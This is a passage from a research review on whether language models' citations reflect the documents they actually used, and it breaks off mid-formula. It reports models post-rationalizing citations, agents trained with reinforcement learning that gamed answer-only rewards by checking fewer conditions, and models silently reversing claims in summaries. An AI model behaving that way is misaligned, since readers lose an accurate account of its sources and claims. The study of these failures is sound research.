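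Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Search-R1 earns its reward when its answer exactly matches the reference, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025). *ReSearch* (2025) bases the reward on the answer's word overlap with the correct answer and on the output's format. *R-Search* (2025) adds a reward for evidence. The agent writes out the evidence it found, a second model answers the question from that evidence, and the agent earns more if the second answer is also right. None of these rewards depends on whether the citation marker after a sentence points to the passage the sentence came from.

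The table gives the attributable rates for relevant but uncited passages.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent showed a significant improvement on any set. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, but that is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions. On RAGTruth the rate was only 2.9% to begin with, so it couldn't have fallen that far. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so the training could have nearly halved the rate. The results are therefore too imprecise to support Khan and Bhuyan's claim that such training teaches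 a model nothing about honest citing.

The only significant change was in R-Search, which got worse, following the planted words more often than the original model on all four sets. On RAGTruth, which supplied the most claims, its rate rose from 2.9% to 5.9%. The rise is not significant with random passages, or when one counts citations anywhere in the answer. The result also comes from a single agent, so it is weak evidence that this kind of training harms citation in general.

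Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in what the agents found could not affect the comparison. This was reasonable, but it was unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search in several rounds and to write in their own format. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, against 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results may not carry over to agents that search for themselves. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since it included no model trained on the same data by other means.

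In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested agents that searched live, but they measured whether the cited pages supported the answer, not whether the agent had used them. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on hard questions that require several searches, and split each question into the separate facts that a correct answer must satisfy, about ten on average. A judge model counted how many of those facts the cited pages supported. The average was 6.2 before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, it fell to 5.3, and the average number of cited pages fell from 3.8 to 3.5. The agent had learned to settle on an answer after checking only some of the conditions in the question. When the reward also counted supported facts, the averages rose to 6.6 facts and 4.3 pages.

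Rewarding a model's reasoning directly has a similar effect. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a score for how well Search-R1's reasoning matched the information it retrieved rose from 0.734 to 0.853 when the reward included that match. This result concerns reasoning rather than citations, but together with Zhang and colleagues' results, it suggests that training improves what the reward measures and can let other things get worse.

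An agent rewarded for citations could collect the reward by citing everything it has retrieved, so *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) penalizes irrelevant citations, and Zhang and colleagues count no more than 20 cited addresses per answer. Both schemes would still give the full reward to an agent that answers from memory and then finds good pages to support the answer. Such a reward could therefore encourage post-rationalization as long as the citations are correct.

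Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test during training. After each answer, a program would plant a few of the answer's words in an uncited passage, run the model again and penalize it if the citation moved. This would need no judge model and little compute, but they have not tried it. If the program always put the words at the end of a passage, as they did in their own test, the model might learn to ignore stray words there without getting better at citing the passage it used.

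## Experiments that change a fact in the documents

Value substitution tests whether an answer depends on the facts in the passages, which the planting test cannot show because it leaves those facts unchanged. An experimenter replaces a fact with a false one in every passage and asks the question again. The model took its answer from the passages if it now gives the false fact, and from memory if it repeats the original.

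The method is older than the current interest in citations. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War, and gave it a text in which they had changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". The model still answered "Germany". They summarized such results as

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers).

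The ratio rose with size across four versions of one model, the largest with 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Abbas and colleagues applied the method to answers with citations, and their rates have the same form as this ratio.

### The first iPhone

Abbas and colleagues took 800 questions from ASQA, a collection of factual questions that take a few sentences to answer. They gave each of six open models five retrieved passages per question. A program looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It changed that number throughout the passages, including their titles, and the model answered again.

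One question was when Apple made the first iPhone. The program changed 2007 to 1967 in the passages, and Qwen2.5-7B replied that the phone "was made and released on June 29, 1967", citing passages 2 and 4. The answer is absurd, but the citation is faithful because the date came from the passages. The table shows how the program would have labelled other, hypothetical replies.

| Reply after the change to 1967 | Label |
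|---|---|
| It came out in 1967 | From the passages |
| It came out in 2007 | From memory |
| The passages give 1967, but it came out in 2007, so they may contain an error | From the passages, with an objection |
| Both years, with no objection | Discarded |
| Steve Jobs introduced it in San Francisco | Discarded |

The program also dropped any question that itself contained the number, since the model could then read it there.

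The same model was asked when the Seljuk Empire began and answered from memory. The passages now gave the date as 1866, but the model answered 1037 and cited passages 1 and 2, though no passage still gave that date.

Changing the fact in every passage is important. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models leaned towards the original answer when only some of the documents had been changed. It also reports that 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory when all of the documents had been changed.

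### How often the models answered from memory

| Model | Answers from memory | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Answers from memory that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5% to 9.3% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1% to 11.2% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0% to 11.2% | 35 of 35 |
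| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4% to 16.9% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6% to 19.4% | 66 of 70 |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, but this trend depends mainly on the smallest and largest models. The 3B and 7B models had almost the same rate. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size, and more often than the 14B Qwen model.

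The four models above 1.5B parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, and to a similar 93% to 98% of the claims they took from the passages. A reader therefore can't treat a citation as a sign that the model used its documents. The two smallest models attached citations much less often to both kinds of claim.

### What the model already knew

To see how prior knowledge affects the rate, Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages. It could produce the value for 220 claims but not for 205 others. When it answered with the altered passages, 13.2% of the claims in the known group came from memory, against 2.9% in the unknown group. This is the most important result for anyone whose documents cover events absent from a model's training data, because the model then has to take the fact from the documents or make it up.

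The 2.9% comes from only six claims in one model, so the true figure could easily be twice as high. Those six claims are also odd because the model gave a date that it could not produce without the passages. The passages may have helped it recall the original date, or they may still have contained a clue to it. Even in the known group, the model followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220 claims, so being able to recall a fact doesn't usually lead it to ignore a document that contradicts that fact.

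Unfamiliar documents also contain familiar facts. A report about last week's events may mention the year a treaty was signed or a city's population, which a model could supply from memory. The lower rate should therefore apply to the new facts in such a report, and the higher rate to the background facts.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes newer agents that search for themselves. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, one model got 44.5% right within four attempts without searching. When the models could search, more than half of their queries started from an idea in their own reasoning rather than from a page they had found. This seems likely to produce post-rationalized citations, because an agent that guesses an answer and then searches for support will cite the page that confirms its guess.

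But the pages did influence the answers. When the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer, the models averaged 6.2% with search and 26.1% without it. The agents often failed to give an answer they could have remembered, either because they found no confirmation or because the remaining documents misled them. So an agent may remember an answer but report it only after finding a page that supports it. A citation to that page can be causally faithful even though the answer came from memory.

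The same researchers wrote 335 questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without searching, every model scored below 2%, so the agents could no longer rely on memory. With searching, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets. The study did not test the agents' citations.

### How far the date moves

The rates also depend on how wrong the new date is.

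| Distance from the original date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a claim that the iPhone dates from 1807 shows good judgement, but the test counts this as answering from memory. Abbas and colleagues therefore say that their rate partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest change comes closest to testing where the answer came from, so 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates for these two models than the figures in the main table.

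In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found the same pattern in larger commercial models. They multiplied drug doses and sports records in the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth. When a document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 45 mg instead of the correct 30 mg, GPT-4o repeated that figure. When the document gave 300 mg, it went back to its own answer of 20 mg, which was also wrong.

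In the first run of a value-substitution test, the passages and the model's memory usually agree. In the second run they conflict, and the conflict itself may change how the model answers. A model could take 1037 from a passage in the first run and fall back on memory only when the passage gives 1866 instead. The test would then count a faithful citation as unfaithful. A model could also answer from memory in the first run and use the passages only when they disagree with its memory, in which case the test would count an unfaithful citation as faithful. The measured rates are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on how often models post-rationalize in normal use.

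With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate also rose with the number of worked examples of a cited answer in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four. Varying the number of passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

### The date in the title

The program originally changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might then say that the games took place in 2029. If the model answered 2016, the program counted the answer as coming from memory, although the model could have read the year in the title.

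Abbas and colleagues discovered the mistake when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the program's labels. The judges disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 answers, and 15 of those disagreements came from this mistake. In 31% to 95% of the answers labelled as memory, depending on the model and question set, the original value was still visible in a title or the question.

Correcting the error reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Before the correction, every measured rate, including those on two other question sets, was between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues had taken this as a sign that the result was stable. Any study that substitutes facts could make the same mistake.

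Some clues probably remain even in the corrected version. The program changes only one number in the passage, so an article about the Seljuk Empire could still contain other eleventh-century dates. A model that rejects the substituted date, 1866, because of them has used the passage, even if the program labels its answer as memory.

### How reliable the labels are

As a second check, three graduate students judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B under the corrected procedure. Their majority verdict matched the program's label in 82.8% of cases. Individual students agreed with one another in 75% to 81% of cases, so the program did about as well as a person would.

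In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program attributed the answer to the passages and the students attributed it to memory. In 15 of those, the model had repeated the false date while objecting to it. Neither attribution is clearly right, since an answer that gives both dates draws on both sources.

The 14B model produced 140 answers that disputed the altered source, about a quarter of its records. Llama-3.1-8B produced five, Qwen2.5-7B one and the smaller models none. Abbas and colleagues count these 140 answers as coming from the passages, which gives the rate of 13.3%. Leaving them out raises it to 20.0%, and counting them all as memory, as the students tended to do, would raise it to 47%. For this model, the choice of label affects the rate more than the size of the date change does.

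The test also covers only claims with a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers had such a claim, compared with 16.5% and 21.8% on the other two question sets, which ask for long explanations and lists. The rates on those two sets were 4.5% and 2.4%, but they are based on only four and three answers. Another 19% to 24% of records were discarded because the new answer gave neither value. Nobody knows whether models treat names, causes or judgements the same way they treat dates.

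### Models that dispute or rewrite a source

When a model has reason to doubt a document, the most useful reply is probably an objection that tells the reader what the source says and gives a reason to check it. Qwen2.5-14B was asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired and was given passages edited to say 2029. It gave that date with citations, then warned that the dates seemed too high and might be a mistake. About four fifths of the model's objections concerned a possible but incorrect year, which it could recognize as wrong only from its own knowledge.

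Other models change what the source says without telling the reader. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair had the same structure and style, but one made a claim the models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. The models summarized each document, and a model judge decided whether the summary reported the claim as written. Softening, correcting or reversing the claim counted against the model, as did refusing to summarize the document, but adding a separate note that the claim was false did not.

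All 22 model versions reported the agreeable claims more faithfully than the conflicting ones. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and tended to grow with model size. It was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported 66.7% of the conflicting claims faithfully.

These figures overstate the problem for ordinary factual reports, because many of the documents contained health misinformation or social prejudice, which developers train models to reject. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary, the average gap for the open models was 30.6 points on documents of that kind but 9.5 on mathematics and ordinary facts. The gap was only 0.5 points on questions where the models had no firm answer of their own. This fits the Qwen2.5-7B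 result, in which the model seldom answered from memory when it had not already learned the date.

The failures also differ in how easily a reader can notice them. On the sensitive documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting claims and silently reversed only 1.3%. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3, an open model, silently reversed 46.9%. The version before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, silently reversed 6.2%. When Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on real social media posts containing health misinformation, they found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. The models mostly weakened the claims instead. The study did not ask the models for citations, but a citation attached to a reversed summary would send the reader to a document that contradicts it.

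*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models object to a wrong document, as Qwen2.5-14B sometimes did. The study gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models questions on health, economics and psychology that every model reliably answered correctly, along with documents arguing for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test that also included two older sets of questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the open models often mentioned it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation shown to the user.

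In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A false claim that looks reasonable is therefore likely to appear in the answer without a warning. If the model cites the document for that claim, the citation will be faithful, because the claim came from the document.

### What planting and substitution count

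The planting rates and the substitution rates look comparable, and both papers discuss post-rationalized citations, but they measure different things.

| | Planting test | Value substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Words from the answer go into one uncited passage | A number changes in every passage |
| Result measured | Whether the citation moves | Whether the answer keeps the old number |
| Rate is a share of | Altered passages | Answers giving the old or the new number |
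| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9% to 14.8% | 8.2% on ASQA |

A model could do badly on one test and perfectly on the other. A model that reads every answer from the passages but chooses its citations by matching words would always follow a changed date, but planted words would often mislead it. A model that answers from memory and cites by meaning would do the reverse. The 14.0% that Khan and Bhuyan measured on one set of questions and the 8.2% for the same model on ASQA therefore don't confirm or contradict each other, and it makes no sense to add them.

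Abbas and colleagues say their rates are lower than those reported for Command-R+ partly because the tests differ. The reason they call most important is that an old date left in a title can inflate the result. This explains why their own early rates were too high, but it can't explain the planting rates, because the planting test changes no facts and so leaves no old value behind.

Like planting, value substitution doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that point to an unused passage. It comes closer because it tests whether the answer depends on the documents, but it doesn't test whether the model cited the passage it used. If two passages contain the new date and the model cites the one it didn't use, the test will count the claim as coming from the documents and miss the citation error.

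### Newer and closed models

Abbas and colleagues tested small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024. The trend within the Qwen family suggests that larger models would answer from memory more often, but they did not test this. Better training could make a large model follow its documents more closely, or flag conflicts between the documents and its memory more often.

The researchers say they tested only open models because their method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which companies do not reveal for their leading systems. The detector they built does need those probabilities, but measuring how often a model answers from memory requires only asking the question twice. Anyone who can give a commercial model the passages could run that test. Nobody appears to have published it for a commercial model that also cites its sources, although several studies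 have run it without citations.

In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o adopted the document's false value in 60.8% of the cases where only its own answer was right, and kept its own answer in 32.7%. Claude Opus adopted the false value in 31.3% and kept its own answer in 58.5%. These figures give memorization ratios of 35% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Opus, far above the 13.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on facts it knew. But Wu and colleagues included some absurd changes that a model should reject, such as a city renamed "Simpsonsopolis".

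More recent models gave almost the opposite result. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked 450 factual questions, mostly about films and books, and put one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the false sentence, the models had answered only about half of the questions correctly, but they followed it nearly as often on the best-known facts. The scoring had no category for answers that followed the false sentence but also objected to it.

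Small changes to the conversation had a large effect on how often models followed the false sentence. When GPT-5.5 had already given its own answer in an earlier turn, it followed the sentence 84.0% of the time overall and 71.0% of the time on the best-known facts. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for the best-known facts, but in its results that is the figure for the least known.) The three commercial models followed the sentence in only 6% to 12% of cases when instructed to use their own knowledge, and in every case when instructed to use only the document.

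Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows a false sentence about a film almost every time, yet fails to report a third of the conflicting claims in the documents that Zahraei and colleagues wrote. These results can both be right, since one study used harmless trivia and the other used many claims that the model's training discourages it from repeating. No single rate will describe how a model uses its sources, so a useful measurement would have to use the documents and instructions of the system being assessed.

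Such a measurement looks affordable, since Jeripity Venkata paid about 95 dollars for 8,970 queries to five models. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) also repeated a commercial agent's work under controlled conditions. They saved the searches and web pages from GPT-5.4's answers to 129 everyday questions. For 113 of these, they rewrote one page as continuous prose or with headings and lists, keeping its facts the same, varied the order of two pages, and had the model write the final answer again. Replacing a date in the saved pages would take little extra work.

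They also found that 15% of the model's decisions about whether to cite a page changed when they repeated part of the experiment with exactly the same input. Abbas and colleagues avoided this problem by having their open models always choose the most probable next word. With a commercial model, an experimenter would need to run both the original and the altered version several times, since one changed answer could be due to chance.

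## Detecting and preventing citations the model did not use

Planting and substitution require altered documents and a second run of the model, so they suit experiments better than working systems. To warn a reader about a particular citation, a developer needs a signal from the original run. One possible source is the model's internal state as it writes the citation marker.

### How a small model decides to cite

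Van Dort and Heuss searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the components that produce citation markers. Their method, activation patching, copies the activity of one component between the paired runs described earlier, with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and measures how far the model's next-word preference moves. Let *D* be the model's score for an opening bracket minus its score for a full stop. Then

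score = (*D* after copying − *D* with the irrelevant document) ÷ (*D* with the relevant document − *D* with the irrelevant document).

If *D* is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after copying, the score is 3 ÷ 6, which means the component restored half of the difference.

In the question about Uganda's capital, the process starts in the model's first layer, at the word "Uganda" in the document. Information from there reaches the same word in the question and marks it as a name that also appears in the document. Many components in the middle layers then pass this signal on, and later ones raise the score of the bracket. Disrupting a single component in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must be met at the same time before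 the model cites.

The answer word, "Kampala", has a comparatively weak influence, which is surprising if the model cites a document because it took the answer from there. The word may still play a part, because the marker comes directly after it and the model has to predict the marker from that position. Van Dort and Heuss also describe the decision as coming together there. Their result suggests that most of the information behind the decision comes from earlier in the text, where the names match.

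Van Dort and Heuss also tried to correct the model's citations by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Multiplying the output of one set by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the output of another set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. But when they applied a single setting to the whole collection of questions, strengthening the components produced more good citations and slightly more bad ones, and weakening them reduced both. The components seem to control how readily the model cites. They counted a citation as good if the document was relevant, so the experiment can't show whether the extra citations were faithful.

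The same adjustment also improved results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, but they remained poor. The share of answers that cited all the necessary documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some of the failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a citation marker. The patching covered only documents with one fixed sentence pattern.

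### Internal signs of a bad citation

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, examined longer texts. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, wrote reports from up to 15 documents. At each citation number, the researchers calculated four scores from the model's internal activity:

- contextual alignment, or how closely the model's state at the citation resembles the document text it is attending to;
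- attention to the very first token of the input, which they believe helps the model combine information;
- parametric force, or how strongly the layers that hold much of the model's learned knowledge change its state;
- pathway alignment, or whether those layers and the attention layers push that state in the same direction.

In the 3B model, all four scores were higher for correct citations. In the 8B model, the most accurate classifier associated correct citations with lower pathway alignment. Dassen and colleagues conclude that the internal signature of a correct citation changes with model size. The evidence for this is thin, because another classifier performed almost identically on the 8B model but associated correct citations with higher alignment, as in the 3B model. The researchers also used all of the 3B model's components but only the most informative quarter of the 8B model's.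 Still, a developer should not assume that a detector built for one model will work on another.

The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad citation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. FACTUM's best result was 0.737, on the 8B model. Only a third of the citations it flagged were bad, in a set where 19% of all citations were bad. The improvement of up to 37.5% over earlier methods reported in the abstract is relative to a method that scored 0.536, but perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the model's words were according to its own predictions, scored 0.670 without any training.

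A larger model assigned these labels by judging whether the cited document supported the statement, so they don't show whether the document shaped it. High parametric force raises a citation's score, perhaps because a model is more likely to cite correctly when it has learned the fact in training. The scores could therefore mislead by making a citation look especially trustworthy when the model recalled the claim from training and then matched it to a supporting document.

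### Ten detectors on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues used value substitution to label each answer by its origin, either the passages or the model's memory. They used these labels to compare ten detection methods on all six models.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's probabilities at the disputed word when the passages are removed (two versions) | 0.79 |
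| The same kind of change over the whole sentence (two versions) | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Effect of removing passages, or keeping only some, on the claim's probability (four versions) | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Entailment by the best-matching passage | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin, a rule for choosing between memory and passages | 0.46 |

The best method runs the model over the finished answer twice, once with the passages and once without, and generates no new text. Suppose an answer dates the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1037. The program compares the model's next-word probabilities from the two runs at the point where the date appears. If 1037 was already highly probable without the passages, adding them changes little, and the program treats the date as probably having come from training. If the probability was spread over many possibilities without the passages but falls almost entirely on 1037 with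 them, the date probably came from the passages.

Most of the information comes from the run without passages. Probabilities measured with the passages present were no better than chance on five of the six models. This is a serious problem for any detector that relies on the model's confidence as it writes, because a supporting passage makes the model confident whether or not it already knew the fact. Abbas and colleagues did not test detectors that read attention or hidden states, which might contain more information.

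The mean of 0.79 somewhat overstates the method's performance. It includes 0.88 for the smallest model, which had only six answers from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.70. The experimenters also specified which word the method should examine. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668 when the method had to search all the eligible numbers in an answer, about four on average.

A more basic weakness is that the contrast measures whether the model could produce a fact without passages, not whether it used them in its answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.812 for facts the model could not produce without passages and 0.651 for facts it could. Most answers from memory concerned facts in the second group, so the detector performed worse on the group that contained most of the failures.

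### What deleting a passage measures

Several of the weaker methods remove a passage and measure how much less probable the claim becomes. ContextCite does this more thoroughly by removing many random combinations of text and estimating from the results how much each part contributed. With 64 combinations per claim, it scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.541.

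Abbas and colleagues argue that deletion and substitution measure different things. Deletion measures how much the answer needs a passage, which may be very little if other passages or the model's memory supply the same fact. Substitution makes the passages contradict the model's memory, so the answer has to follow one or the other.

This explains why removing single passages works badly, but it doesn't explain all the results, since the best detector is also a deletion method. It removes all the passages at once and then looks at a single word. Abbas and colleagues also expected shifting the passages' support towards a competing value to reveal more than deletion, but the one informative version that did not reuse the edit behind the labels scored 0.656, slightly below its two controls. Making the sources compete is evidently not enough to produce a good detector.

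Deletion can still help find supporting text. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested ContextCite on this task, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's F1, a combined measure of citation precision and recall, was 19.7 out of 100 when it was simply told to cite and 68.9 when ContextCite chose the citations using 256 deletions. A method can thus be good at finding text that supports a claim but, at least on Qwen2.5-7B, useless for telling where the claim came from.

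### Why the entailment checks failed

Abbas and colleagues tried four entailment models on the answers of all six language models. The 24 AUROC values averaged 0.532, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers say this is because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it wrote, so the citation is bound to pass a test of support.

In their experiment, however, the cited passages did not agree with the answers from memory. The program had replaced the original value in every passage, so none of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory cited a passage containing the answer's value. For example, a competent checker should have rejected the Seljuk answer, which gave 1037 while its cited passages gave 1866. But on average the entailment model scored the answers from memory higher than the answers from the passages, 0.329 against 0.214.

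A simple text search would have done much better. Of the 373 cited claims that did come from the passages, 96.5% pointed to a passage containing the stated value. If the search had flagged every citation whose passage lacked the value, it would have caught all 35 answers from memory and raised about 13 false alarms, for a precision of 73%. Much of the failure in this experiment therefore came from the checkers, which apparently miss a changed number when the passage is otherwise on topic. All four were small specialized models, and a large language model of the kind that recent audits use as a judge might well have detected the contradiction.

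The structural argument is correct for unedited passages. As in the Berlin example, the cited passage supports the claim, so neither an entailment check nor the text search can detect a problem. This follows from the definition of a correct but unfaithful citation, and the AUROC of 0.51 is not further evidence for it.

Documents also contradict a model's memory outside experiments, for example when someone new has taken office since the model was trained. A model that names the previous officeholder but cites a document naming the new one makes the same mistake as the model that wrote 1037. A good support check can catch this mistake, so better checkers are useful even though they can't identify post-rationalized citations in general.

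### When a flag is worth raising

A detector that is often wrong may still be useful if missing an unfaithful citation is costly. Abbas and colleagues count a false flag as a cost of 1 and a missed answer from memory as a cost of *c*. If a detector flags *n* claims with precision *p*, it avoids *pn* misses and creates (1 − *p*)*n* false flags. The net benefit is

*c* × *pn* − (1 − *p*)*n* = *n*(*p*(1 + *c*) − 1),

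which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). The highest precision they found for any model was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. For 100 flags at that precision, the result depends entirely on *c*.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision needed to break even | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Benefit of 45 correct flags | 45 | 225 |
| Cost of 55 false flags | 55 | 55 |
| Net benefit | −10 | +170 |

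At a precision of 0.45, the detector's flags are worth acting on if missing a citation the model didn't use is at least about 1.2 times as bad as flagging one it did use. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to act on, which holds if the two errors are equally bad. But they also say that a miss is worse, because a false flag only makes someone check a sound citation.

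The 0.45 is a best case, however. When a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, the detector reduced total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but did not reduce it for three of the other models. The largest reduction was 46%, for the 14B model when a miss counted five times as much (*c* = 5), and it required flagging 35% of all claims. Some of that reduction owes little to the detector, because about one in five of the 14B model's scored claims came from memory, which already exceeds the required precision of 0.17. Flagging every citation would therefore be better than flagging none, though it would give readers no information about any particular claim.

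The rule also assumes that a correct flag is useful. A reader who opens a flagged citation may find a passage that fully supports the claim, but the passage will not show whether the model used it. The flag then helps only if the reader can act on it in another way, such as by looking for independent evidence.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

Prevention could avoid some of these problems, for example by making the system select its evidence before it writes. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) divides the work into selecting short pieces of source text, planning the sentences and writing them one by one. The citations come from the selected text. The paper reports that its much shorter citations cut fact-checking time by almost half, with little effect on their accuracy.

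Because the model selects the text before writing the sentence, the cited text could have caused the sentence, which is impossible when the search for support comes after writing. If the writing step receives only the selected text, the other passages cannot be the source. But the model can still draw on its memory at every step. If it already knows the answer, it could select text to match, and the post-rationalization would then happen earlier. The reported results cover the quality of the text and its citations and the time needed to check them, but not whether the selected text determined the claims.

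The support results also depend on the implementation. In *C²-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the same three steps on Llama3-8B with a general toolkit and obtained an average citation F1 of 23.6 on three question sets, compared with 35.3 from simply instructing the model to cite. The lower score may be due more to a small model's limited ability to follow several stages than to the idea.

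Yu and colleagues' remedy ties each citation marker to the content of its passage. Ordinarily the marker "[2]" is the same symbol whatever passage 2 contains. They replace its internal representation with an average of the representations of the words in the passage, and train the model to choose the marker that best fits what it has just written. Their strongest version scored 53.2, against 50.3 for the best earlier method. An entailment model produced these scores, so they measure only whether the cited passages support the answer. Choosing a marker by its fit with the finished sentence could strengthen the tendency to cite whatever resembles the answer, and the paper reports no planting or substitution test that would reveal this.

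### Rewarding citations that affect the answer

A training reward can refer to causal effect directly. Khan and Bhuyan found no significant improvement in citing from rewards based mainly on correct answers, but Chuang and colleagues at Meta and MIT built a reward from the cited text itself. They first measure necessity, which is how much less probable a statement becomes when the cited sentences are removed. They then measure sufficiency, which is how well its probability holds up when only those sentences remain. If *r* is the statement, *C* the full set of documents and *E* the cited sentences, the two measures are

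necessity = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

sufficiency = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*).

When they add the two, the terms for the full documents cancel:

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*).

The simplest version of SelfCite leaves the answer unchanged. For each statement in it, the model proposes ten sets of citations, many of them duplicates, and the program keeps the set with the highest reward. In one summary of a government report, the model had cited an irrelevant sentence and missed a relevant one. SelfCite chose a set that corrected both mistakes, although its reward was only slightly higher (0.578 against 0.547).

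Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the better citations. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text, and they corrected for length to prevent this. Without the correction, citation precision on one question set fell from 77.9 to 62.9. With it, training and selection together raised the average F1 on five sets from 73.8 to 79.1.

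SelfCite optimizes a causal quantity, but its published gains are in support, because GPT-4o judged its citations by whether the cited text supported the statements. Abbas and colleagues calculated similar quantities for the claims in their own study and found that these only weakly predicted a claim's origin, with a mean AUROC of 0.59 for necessity and 0.67 for sufficiency.

Facts the model learned in training are the difficult case for SelfCite too. If the model would write "Berlin" with or without document 1, both probabilities in the reward are high and the reward is close to zero. The selection procedure still cites the highest-scoring set, however low its score. It can choose a better passage to cite, but it cannot make an existing answer depend on that passage.

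### Making the answer follow the documents

Context-aware decoding works on the answer instead of the citation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compare the model's probabilities for each next word with and without the documents, and exaggerate the difference. This is nearly the same contrast that Abbas and colleagues found most useful for detection. For a possible next word *y*, the adjusted weight is

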